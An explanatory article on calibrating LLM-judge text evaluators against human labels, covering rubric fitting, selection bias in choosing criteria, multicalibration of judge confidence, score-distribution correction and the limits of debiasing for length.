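# Calibrating automatic text evaluators against human labels, and how far labels can stand in for preferences

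## What does it mean to calibrate an automatic evaluator to human labels?

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or compares generated texts in place of a person. Developers of chatbots, translation systems and summarisers use these programs because people are too slow and expensive to reread thousands of outputs each time a system changes, which may be every week. The usual evaluator today is an LLM judge, a large language model that receives a text and instructions and returns a score or a verdict. Calibrating an evaluator means making its judgements agree with those of people, nearly always starting with a small set of texts that people have already judged.

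### From counting words to prompting a model

Generated text is hard to score because most requests have many good answers. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. But two good summaries of the same article may share few phrases, and a bad summary may match a good one almost word for word but name the wrong person.

The first widely used metrics counted shared words. BLEU (2002, for translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) measure how far a text overlaps with references, which are example answers written by people. Both take little compute, and anyone can trace how they produce a score. But they often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity, according to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Learned metrics came next. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations, so "doctor" and "physician" count as close. COMET and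 BLEURT go further by training on human judgements of earlier outputs. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports correlations with human judgement ranging from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to above 0.9 for trained metrics on translation between languages with plentiful data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

An LLM judge needs neither a reference nor training on human scores. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared older and newer types of evaluator on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with expert ratings. The average rank correlation with the experts was 0.19 for the simplest form of ROUGE and 0.23 for BERTScore. The best of the smaller learned metrics reached 0.47, and GPT-4 reached 0.49 with a prompt that contained no scoring criteria. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result helps explain why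 the field moved to LLM judges, since a general-purpose model had matched specialised metrics.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked their judge against human judgments. That is little checking for a method with an obvious circularity, in which one language model grades another's writing.

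### Labels, panels and criteria

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable. It has 10,000 answers on file. People have marked 200 of them as acceptable or unacceptable, and an LLM judge can mark all 10,000.

Each mark a person gives is a human label, which is a score, category or choice recorded for a text or pair of texts under given instructions. The 200 answers with their labels form the labelled set, which some papers call a golden set, and the people who supplied the labels are the panel. If three people read each answer and the company keeps the majority vote, that vote is a pooled label. The written scoring rules given to the judge are its criteria, or rubric. They might state that a wrong price makes an answer unacceptable but a spelling mistake does not.

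The panel also works from instructions, which may not match the judge's criteria. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) looked at how three papers had asked LLM judges to rate fluency on SummEval. One paper used the human raters' definition with an irrelevant addition about "disfluency", another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The human raters had assessed five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas the judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. When judge and panel disagree in such a study, the cause may be the model or the difference in what they were asked.

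The format of a question affects a judge's results even when the wording does not change. A judge can score one text at a time (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank a list, and Li and colleagues warn that results from one format cannot be reliably converted to another. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then not prefer A when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

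### A model of preferences or a set of examples

A company that has gathered human judgements can use them in two quite different ways.

It can train a model of what people prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns every answer a single number, to thousands of such choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(x, A) is the reward for answer A to prompt x, then

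P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The network can then score answers that nobody has read. Developers use these scores mainly to train other models through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

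In *Lecture 8* of a course on that kind of training, Lambert lists some of what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The theoretical justification for using one number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. Lambert thinks that in practice essentially none of the axioms hold. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex.

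The other way is to keep the judgements as examples. Developers tune or correct an existing evaluator until its outputs match the 200 labels, which stand in for preferences, so nobody fits a model of the preferences themselves. Liu and colleagues, whose method AutoCalibrate works this way, give practical reasons for it. Training takes computing power and access to a model's weights, and a company that rents its judge through an API doesn't have that access. Labels are also easier to collect, check and merge than a finished rubric that experts agree on.

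This second route does not assume that preferences fit on one scale, but it still depends on the raters' preferences. If those drift or depend on framing, so do the labels. The labelled set is also small. A reward model extrapolates, well or badly, from thousands of comparisons to answers unlike any in its training data, whereas a labelled set contains no information about kinds of answer it does not include. If none of the 200 answers concerns refunds, the judge will grade answers about refunds according to its own training and whatever the criteria cover, so it could match all 200 labels and still grade those answers badly.

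The two routes overlap in places. COMET trains directly on human scores, and some of the corrections described below fit a small statistical model on top of a judge. The labelled-set approach differs in that it leaves the judge itself unchanged and uses the labels only to steer it or correct its output.

### Three jobs with one name

Papers use "calibration" for at least three jobs, which take the same labels as input and deliver different things.

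One is fitting the criteria. The company finds that its judge accepts answers with out-of-date prices while the panel rejects them, so it adds a line about prices to the rubric and runs the judge again. A person can make such edits, or a program can search for them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for developers. It generates several candidate evaluators for each criterion, has the user grade some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and favours the candidates that fail the bad outputs and pass the good ones.

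Another kind of calibration adjusts single verdicts after the judge has given them. Say the judge reports 90% confidence that an answer is acceptable, but the panel accepted only 70% of the answers with that rating. The company then treats 90% as 70%. This is closest to the ordinary statistical sense, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends the requirement to groups of cases. For instance, the judge's confidence should match the human preference rate among pairs where one answer is longer, and among pairs where one answer comes from the judge's own model family. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) calibrates scores instead, using a small labelled set to learn how to map the judge's scale onto the human one.

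The last job is to correct a total. The company wants to know what share of the 10,000 answers is acceptable, and uses the labelled set to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted texts that the judge also accepts, and specificity is the share of human-rejected texts that it also rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If people would accept 6,000 of the 10,000 answers, such a judge accepts, on average, 5,400 of those and 1,200 of the other 4,000. The raw score is 66%, and correcting for both kinds of error brings it back to 60%.

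A judge can get the total number of acceptable answers right and still misjudge many individual answers. If people would accept 7,500 of the answers, the same judge wrongly rejects 750 and wrongly accepts 750, so its total is exactly right even though 1,500 of its verdicts are wrong. Similarly, correcting the total in the 60% case does not identify the 1,200 bad answers that the judge accepted. An accurate total is enough for a company that wants to compare two versions of its assistant, but a company that wants to stop bad answers before customers see them needs better verdicts.

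### From what people value to a claim about a system

In all three jobs the human label is the target. Whether it is a good target depends on a chain that begins well before anyone runs a judge:

what people value → what a rater would judge on reflection → the recorded label → the pooled label → the evaluator's verdict → a claim about the system

For example, a customer asks an assistant whether the warranty covers a cracked screen. The assistant correctly says that it does not, but takes four paragraphs to do so and leaves out the cheap repair service. The customer values honesty, a quick reply and a working phone. A careful rater with time to think might find both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" defensible, but the form allows only one choice, and the rater, forty answers into the session, ticks "acceptable". A second rater agrees and a third does not, so the file records only the pooled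 label, "acceptable". The automatic judge also returns "acceptable". Its verdict is one of 10,000 summarized in a sentence such as "83% of the assistant's answers are acceptable", and someone decides to release the new version based on that figure.

Social scientists have long worried about the early steps in turning a concept into measurements. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats AI evaluation as a problem of social measurement and borrows a scheme from political science with four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. The instruments include the annotation guidelines and the rule for pooling labels, and choosing the raters is part of building them. To count demeaning remarks in a model's output, one might ask sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers,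 who would each bring a different kind of knowledge. Keeping the levels separate allows people without the technical skill to debug a prompt to take part in a dispute over what "acceptable" should mean.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the options a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from the option that is recorded. The two can differ because the rater's attention lapsed, or because the form allowed only one choice when the rater thought two were reasonable.

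Fitting criteria and adjusting verdicts address the link between the pooled label and the verdict, and correcting a total addresses the step from verdicts to the claim. None of these methods addresses the links before the pooled label, and a high agreement figure doesn't either, whichever measure is used. Chehbouni and colleagues argue in terms of measurement theory that a match with human scores supports a new instrument only if the human scores were valid.

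For the whole chain to hold, five things have to be true.

- The criterion stays fixed while people label. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners at work and saw grading change the graders' criteria, and in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) a user added a criterion for opening hooks only after reading some of the essays.
- Each text has one right label. Lee and colleagues assume this openly, treating disagreement among people as absent or already resolved; Guerdan and colleagues argue that for qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity it often fails.
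- The panel suits the purpose. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores for the same 1,600 summaries correlated 0.55 with a panel of experts and 0.04 with a panel of crowdworkers.
- The labels capture the construct, meaning the quality that the company set out to measure. If raters tick "acceptable" for any polite and confident answer, the labels record manner, and a judge that matches them perfectly will measure manner too.
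- The judge's errors carry over from the labelled texts to new texts and new systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises that anyone who shares one calibration across several models should have to justify it. The company's 200 labels describe the answers of the present assistant, and its successor may go wrong in ways that the judge has never had to catch.

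## How do labelled examples shape an evaluator's criteria?

Many LLM judges of 2023 used prompts that gave only a quality and a scale, such as fluency from 1 to 5. This left the judge to determine what fluency meant and how bad a 2 should be. AutoCalibrate, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses labels to supply these criteria. A language model reads texts that experts have scored, proposes rules that might explain the scores, and writes those rules into the judge's prompt.

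### From scores to rules

An AutoCalibrate prompt contains task instructions, the name of the quality, the criteria, an output format and the text itself. Only the criteria vary. The aim is to find

C* = arg max over C of f(ŝ(C), s),

where s is the list of expert scores for the labelled set, ŝ(C) is the list of scores the judge gives the same texts when its prompt contains the criteria C, and f is a correlation coefficient, which is high when judge and experts put the texts in much the same order. Nobody can solve for the best wording of a paragraph, so the method generates many candidates and tests them.

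Liu and colleagues first gave GPT-4 a few labelled texts, drawn at random, and asked it to draft a scoring rule that explained all the scores. The mix and order of examples in a prompt can affect a model's output, so they repeated this with many different samples. For news summaries, they drew four samples each of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 texts and took three drafts from each sample, which made 60 drafts for every quality being scored.

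GPT-4 then scores the labelled set under each draft of the criteria, and the program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' for a round of rewriting. For each of these drafts, the program collects texts that GPT-4 and the experts scored very differently, and gives GPT-4 one, two or four of them at a time along with the draft. GPT-4 may alter a rule, add one, tighten the wording or make any other change that might improve the criteria. Finally, the program compares the rewrites and the drafts it kept on the labelled set, and selects the criteria with the highest correlation.

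Liu and colleagues print an example from NewsRoom, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The criteria are for fluency.

| Score | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| High | Suitable vocabulary and punctuation, no repetition, the article's tone and style | Adds the correct genre and format: a summary should not be a list of bullet points |
| Medium (3) | Few or minor errors, no repetition, the article's tone and style | Little repetition; an attempt at the right tone, style, genre and format, with some lapses |
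| Low (1 or 2) | Frequent or major errors, wrong tone and style | Adds the wrong genre or format |

The rewrite raised the Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.62 to 0.64. GPT-4 inferred the rule about bullet points from the cases of disagreement. Many readers would call a well-written list fluent, even if it didn't suit a news summary. The rule is in the fluency criteria because it helps predict these raters' fluency scores, which is all the objective measures.

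### What the fitted criteria gained

Liu and colleagues tested AutoCalibrate on six datasets: NewsRoom and SummEval for summaries, SFRES and SFHOT for sentences generated from structured data, and two QAGS sets of summaries that people had checked for factual consistency. GPT-4 was the judge throughout. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human labels.

| Dataset | No criteria | Fitted criteria, no rewriting | Full method |
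|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRoom | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| SummEval | 0.493 | not reported | 0.529 |
| SFRES and SFHOT | 0.344 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| QAGS (both sets) | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.703 |

Where the ablation was run, drafting and filtering criteria account for more of the gain than rewriting them does. But the baseline had no criteria, so some of the gain may come from having any sensible criteria in the prompt rather than from fitting them to labels. The closest test of this is G-Eval, an earlier method that gives GPT-4 criteria and evaluation steps without fitting them to a labelled set. It reached 0.514 on SummEval, 0.015 below AutoCalibrate. That difference is only a rough estimate of the gain from fitting, because G-Eval also averages 20 calls to the model where AutoCalibrate makes one.

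Most of the gain on QAGS came from the set built on CNN articles, where the correlation rose from 0.649 to 0.744, compared with a rise from 0.637 to 0.662 on the other set. The evaluation prompt for both sets allows only two scores, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, but the example criteria that Liu and colleagues print for the CNN set also describe scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A judge that uses these intermediate scores can correlate more closely with graded human labels without being any better at detecting factual errors.

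### Newer judges

These results date from 2023, but the evidence so far suggests that fitted criteria also help newer models, which might be expected to know already what a good summary looks like. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) fitted criteria for six newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated assistants' answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A hand-written rubric gave a mean Spearman correlation of 0.555 with these ratings. In the search, one model criticises the rubric after seeing how it performs on a batch of 64 labelled answers, another rewrites a section, and the program keeps the versions that do best on a fixed set of 400. The best search raised the correlation to 0.674, a gain twice as large as AutoCalibrate's largest average gain, even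 though the starting rubric already had criteria. However, the 0.674 was measured on the same 400 answers that guided the search.

Rewriting the rubric helped only when it drew on the judge's mistakes. Acharya and colleagues had a model write new rubrics without criticism based on those mistakes, and kept the best of up to 15. The mean correlation was between 0.476 and 0.546, lower than with the hand-written rubric, and for one judge the correlation fell to 0.18.

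Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarified a rubric without using any labels. They found the clauses on which five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed most, and had a model clarify them. On SummEval, the judges then agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose by 0.069). But the clearer rubric gave them no information about what the experts wanted, and their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in Kendall's rank correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Clarifying the same number of clauses picked at random from the rest left the judges slightly closer to the experts, if anything.

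A judge needs more of that information for some qualities than for others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on one set of questions about culture. The average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418 for task quality, but 0.207 and 0.239 for two more subjective qualities.

### Should the experts write the criteria instead?

Liu and colleagues understandably prefer labels, which are easy to gather and merge. A crowdsourcing platform can collect scores from many people at once, whereas experts writing a joint rubric must agree on every rule. Experts also often cannot say what they are responding to until they see an example of it.

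One weakness of the argument is that the experts who score texts usually have written instructions already. AutoCalibrate should therefore be compared with a judge that receives those same instructions, but Liu and colleagues did not run that comparison. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one, with a baseline judge that worked from the original human annotation prompt. Its own method used fewer than 100 labels per task. The method generates 17 candidate judges, most of them with a single criterion or a rubric that a model wrote after looking at the feedback, and adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression then weights each candidate roughly in proportion to how strongly its scores vary with the human labels, and the program drops the weak ones and fits again.

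The gains were uneven. With the open model Qwen3-32B as judge, Kendall's correlation rose only from 0.334 to 0.342 on HelpSteer2, whose raters had detailed instructions. It rose from 0.272 to 0.382 on product descriptions rated with a thumbs up or down, and from 0.025 to 0.145 on code suggestions that programmers had accepted or ignored. (Kendall's coefficient usually runs lower than Spearman's, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above.) Labels seem to help most where nobody has specified what people are reacting to. The gains come from the whole method, including the old metrics and the regression, so the fitted criteria account for only part of them. The method can also fail outright. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, on a set of only 72 travel plans, the correlation fell from 0.199 to −0.034.

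Merging labels is easy, but it can also hide disagreements between experts. Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant asks three experts to mark answers as acceptable or not. One rejects out-of-date prices, one rejects rudeness and one rejects long-winded answers. An answer with only one of these faults gets two votes out of three, so the majority label is "acceptable", and no fitted rubric will contain any of the three rules. If the experts had tried to write a rubric together, they would have discovered their disagreement within minutes.

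### Criteria that people can read

Liu and colleagues also argue for writing the fitted rules in plain language, so that people can read them, argue with them and change them by hand. An alternative that takes less work is to skip the rules and put labelled examples straight into the judge's prompt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge built this way, with 20 annotated samples available for the prompt and 10 for testing. Its average match with the human scores, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With ten test samples scored 0, 0.5 or 1, that is about one half-point correction for each quality judged. The gain may well be real, but nobody can read off how the examples changed the judge's criteria.

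When criteria are written down, a reader can spot the bullet-point rule under "fluency" and delete it, but the next round of fitting may undo that edit. Acharya and colleagues tested whether a hand-written rule would survive fitting, using a prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The rule was to send any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer, and the score used in fitting gave no credit for obeying it. When the search could edit the whole prompt section by section, 98% of the versions it tried had lost or reworded the rule. Adding an instruction not to edit the rule prevented deletions, but 73% of versions still reworded it, and the final prompts sent hardly any of the texts containing those words to a human reviewer.

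Even with the rule's text locked, compliance fell from 96.5% to 66.8%, apparently because the optimised text around the rule partly overrode it. The experiment covers one task and one model, and Acharya and colleagues designed it to reward breaking the rule. Still, a company could easily end up in the same position if its lawyers add a rule about refund promises to the judge's criteria and the panel's labels ignore it. Fitting the judge to those labels will tend to weaken the rule, but anyone reading the rubric might still find it there and assume that the judge applies it.

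### Choosing the winner on the labelled set

AutoCalibrate uses the same labelled set to supply examples for drafting criteria, filter the drafts, find where they disagree with the human labels, and choose the final criteria. If the chosen criteria are then evaluated on that set, their score will be too high on average, because selecting the highest score favours criteria that happen to suit those particular texts as well as criteria that are better in general.

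The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the company tries 60 rubrics, and each would match the panel on exactly 80% of answers in the long run. On 200 labelled answers, the measured match for any one of them has a standard error σ of 2.8 percentage points. The expected excess of the best score over the truth is roughly

σ × √(1 − r) × m,

where r is the correlation between different rubrics' sampling errors and m is the expected maximum of 60 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.3. If the errors were independent (r = 0), the winner would appear to match the panel on nearly 87% of answers. In practice the rubrics share a judge and tend to go wrong on the same answers. With r = 0.8 the winner appears to score about 83%, a gain of three points from nothing.

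Liu and colleagues describe no held-out test texts, either in the main paper or in the appendices on settings, prompts and correlation measures, and they do not give the size of the labelled set. Some of the reported gain may therefore be selection bias, and there is no way to tell how much. AutoCalibrate beat the version without criteria on all 14 combinations of dataset and quality, but it used the best of dozens of candidates while the baseline had only one prompt, which biases all 14 comparisons in its favour. The gain is probably real in part, since newer studies also find that criteria fitted to labels help.

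Acharya and colleagues measured the bias directly on the film reviews. Over three runs, the search raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the 300 reviews used for selection, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on separate test reviews. Almost all of the 5.9-point improvement was luck with the selection set. Their result for judges on HelpSteer2 has no separate test set, so some of the rise from 0.555 to 0.674 must also be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the rise is much larger relative to the noise expected from 400 answers and is an average across six judges.

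The remedy is to set some labelled texts aside before drafting begins and score only the final criteria on them. Related texts have to stay on the same side of this split. SummEval contains many summaries of each article, so a random split would put summaries of one article on both sides, and criteria could do well on the test by fitting the quirks of particular articles. Han and Kim avoided this by splitting their data by article. The customer-service company should likewise keep all the answers to one question on the same side.

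### Different rules for the same labels

A held-out test protects against choosing a rule that fits the labels by luck, but more than one rule may still fit them. Suppose every bad answer among the company's 200 contains a factual error and lacks a link to the help pages, while every good answer is correct and has a link. "Reject answers with factual errors" and "reject answers without a link" then fit the labels equally well, both on these answers and on any held-out answers from the same assistant. If the next version of the assistant adds a link to every answer, a judge using the link rule will accept them all, including those with factual errors.

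Rare cases cause the same problem even without such a coincidence. If refund questions make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 200 answers contains two of them on average, and about one sample in seven contains none. Two rubrics that give opposite verdicts on every refund answer but agree on everything else differ by about one percentage point in their agreement with the panel, which is less than the standard error of nearly three points.

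The objective can hide differences between judges too. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a judge that scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 gets the same correlation as one that scores them 3, 4 and 5. If the company releases any answer that scores 4 or more, it will release one answer under the first judge and two under the second.

AutoCalibrate can produce criteria that match the expert labels about equally well but would score other summaries differently. Liu and colleagues compared holistic criteria, which describe good and bad summaries in general, with specific criteria, which define each score, and found no significant difference in how well they matched the experts. In their example for relevance on SummEval, the holistic criteria reached a correlation of 0.56 and the specific ones 0.52. The holistic criteria require concise language without filler, while the specific ones require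 a summary to cover the essential points and leave out unnecessary or misleading information. A summary that covers the right points in padded sentences could lose marks under the holistic criteria and get a 5 under the specific ones. Another set of relevance criteria, in the appendix, rewards a summary that "uses the same or similar terms and expressions as the article". That rule can fit the labels well if the better summaries in the labelled set happen to copy the article closely, but it would then penalise a new system that explains the same points in its own words.

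The rubric that Acharya and colleagues obtained from HelpSteer2 has similar gaps. It requires the judge to give at least a 4 unless it can name a claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer. This may correct a habit of marking too harshly, but it also requires at least a 4 for an answer whose only fault is leaving out a vital warning. The rubric also has elaborate rules for an overall score, but the search measured only the match on the five separate qualities, so the labels could test those rules only through side effects on the other scores.

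One check is to run several of the best-fitting rubrics on unlabelled answers, especially those of the newest system. Where their verdicts differ, the existing labels are not enough to choose between the rubrics, and a few new labels can settle the question. AutoCalibrate's rewriting step calls for the same caution, because it treats strong disagreement between judge and expert as a fault in the criteria. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, distinguishes a judge's uncertainty about expert opinion from real division among the experts. More labels reduce only the uncertainty about expert opinion. If a single expert gave a contested text a 2, rewriting the criteria to fit that score turns one person's reading into a general rule, so the company should have a few more people score the text before changing the rubric.

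## Can an evaluator's verdicts be corrected after it has given them?

A judge with good criteria still makes mistakes, some of them systematic. If it usually reports too much confidence or scores long answers too high, the company can measure that error on its labelled set and adjust each new verdict accordingly, without changing the prompt or the model.

### What 80% confidence should mean

If an evaluator is calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence match the human label. Developers get the confidence by asking the model for a number or by reading the probability it assigns to its verdict. Both tend to be too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better answer in pairs of chatbot answers. Its choices matched people's on 72% of the pairs, and its confidence differed from the rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points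 on average with either method.

This problem persists in newer models. Lail gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and asked it to predict the rolls. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost exactly right.

The simplest repair is a lookup table that replaces each level of confidence with the panel's actual rate of agreement. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the judge has called 1,000 answers acceptable with 80% confidence:

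| Answers | Verdicts at 80% confidence | Panel agreed | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Long | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The bottom row is perfect, so the lookup table changes nothing, yet the judge is badly overconfident about long answers. Multicalibration is the requirement that confidence be right within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Let Y be 1 if the human label is "acceptable" and 0 if not, and let f(X) be the judge's confidence that Y is 1. Then for every group g and every band of confidence I,

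|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{X is in g and f(X) is in I}]| ≤ α·τ_g,

where α is a small tolerance and τ_g is a scale that allows for chance variation in the group.

Groups of answers can overlap, so a separate lookup table for each group may give the same answer different corrections. For example, a long answer about refunds belongs to both the "long" and "refunds" groups. Multicalibration algorithms search for a group and confidence band where the average confidence differs from how often human labels match the verdicts, shift the confidences there, and search again. Each substantial shift reduces the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops.

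### Turning biases into groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies this to judges that choose between two answers. Its method, CallM, treats each known bias as miscalibration on some group of pairs. Pairs are easy to group by whether one answer is longer than, shorter than or the same length as the other. Grouping them by position is harder, because every pair has a first and a second answer. CallM therefore labels the answers A and B by a rule unrelated to quality, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them, and groups the pairs by which label comes first. A judge that favors the first answer will be too confident in A when A comes first and not confident enough in A when B comes first.

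CallM doesn't require anyone to list the groups in advance. It turns both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and uses the difference between them, along with the judge's confidence, as features. A program then searches these features for regions where the confidence is systematically off. The paper proves an upper limit on the bias left in any group, listed or not. The limit is low if the features capture either which pairs belong to the group or how the judge errs on them. If they capture neither, all of the bias can remain. Listing the group removes that risk, but the limit is still higher for rare groups. Other things equal, a group a quarter of the size has a limit twice as high.

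In tests on five human preference datasets, with Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as judge, CallM cut the error linked to position by a median of 64%, the error linked to length by 60% and the error linked to model family by 46%. Existing methods achieved reductions of at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, because some corrected confidences cross 50% and reverse the verdict. If the judge favours A with 55% confidence but the corrected confidence is 40%, switching to B will be right 60% of the time instead of 40%.

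Correcting verdicts this way takes many labels. The worst remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest collection, which had about 74,000 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. A company with 200 labels might manage a rough correction for length, but it probably couldn't discover biases it hadn't thought of. "Bias" here means a departure from the panel's judgments, so if the panel itself prefers long answers, CallM will keep that preference.

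### Scores against comparisons

Many judges give scores rather than probabilities, and their scores are often distributed differently from people's. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, asked whether this is the whole problem, so that a judge's scores reflect the same qualities as the raters' but include, for example, too many 4s. If so, Bayes' rule corrects the scores by multiplying the judge's probability for each score by how often people use that score, dividing by how often the judge does, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if the judge gives a story a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, but uses 4 twice as often as people do and 3 half as often, the corrected probabilities are 0.27 for a 4 and 0.73 for a 3.

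Adjusting the judge's score frequencies did not eliminate the gap between its scores and the raters', even when the human frequencies came from the actual annotations. The average error in scoring coherence fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA, a collection of short stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. So the judge and raters must also disagree about which texts deserve a 4, which adjusting the frequencies cannot fix.

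The same study found that judges often came closer to people when they compared texts instead of scoring them. Its method, PAIRS, sorts texts by repeated comparison and explores both possible orders when the judge is unsure. These are some of the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | Quality and dataset | Direct scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Coherence, SummEval | 0.44 | 0.53 |
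| GPT-4-turbo | Coherence, HANNA | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Consistency, SummEval | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Consistency, SummEval | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2 7B | Coherence, NewsRoom | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Complexity, HANNA | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Pairwise comparison did little to improve judgments of factual consistency on SummEval, probably because 86.7% of the summaries had the top human score, which left most pairs with no real difference to find. The two small models also gained little on HANNA, where the texts are long. All these judges are obsolete, so the gains may differ in size with newer ones, but sorting 1,000 texts still takes about 10,000 comparisons, against 1,000 direct scores.

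### One scale for separate comparisons

A ranking of answers to a warranty question also doesn't show the company whether the best one is any good, or how it compares with an answer about refunds. In a Bradley–Terry model, predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every warranty answer would change none of the predictions.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solve this for search engines, where a judge ranks the documents found for each query. The judge also checks every document against five yes/no criteria of increasing difficulty, from whether the topic is related to the query to whether the treatment is thorough. The criteria are the same for all queries, so they can serve as a common yardstick. The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered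 the same questions. If s is a document's comparison score within query j, then

P(document passes criterion c) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_c(τ_j·s + a_j − β_c)).

Here β_c is the criterion's difficulty and γ_c is how sharply it separates documents. Both are the same for every query, and each query has only its own shift a_j and stretch τ_j. If nearly all the documents for one query fail even the easy criteria, the fit shifts the whole group down. The stretch ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 over the middle 90% of queries, so the same gap in comparison scores could mean three times as large a difference in relevance on one query as on another. The stretch is always positive, so the order of documents within a query never changes.

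Schmidt and colleagues used human grades only to test the fit. They collected 7,080 grades from 46 annotators who saw neither the scores nor the existing relevance labels. The correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. Some of that agreement arises because the annotators answered questions much like the judge's criteria. Cohere funded the work and sells two of the search models ranked in the study. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could link comparisons of chatbot answers in the same way, but they tested the method only on search documents.

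### Subtracting the effect of length

Judges often favour long or elaborate answers, and an obvious remedy is to estimate how much the length is worth and take it off. The usual model adds a length term to Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B))),

where θ is quality, x is length and c is the judge's bias towards length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone cannot determine c. Suppose the judge prefers a long answer to a short one with probability 0.73, a gap of 1 on this scale. The long answer may be better by 1, with no bias at all. The two may be equally good, with the extra length worth 1. Or the long answer may be worse by 1, with the length worth 2. The same trade is open across the whole set of answers: add δx to every quality, subtract δ from c, and every predicted choice stays the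 same. On 48 sets of real verdicts, changing c made no difference to how well the model could fit, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

A program that computes "debiased" scores from comparisons alone therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. That assumption fails on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. After correcting for length there, the method recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

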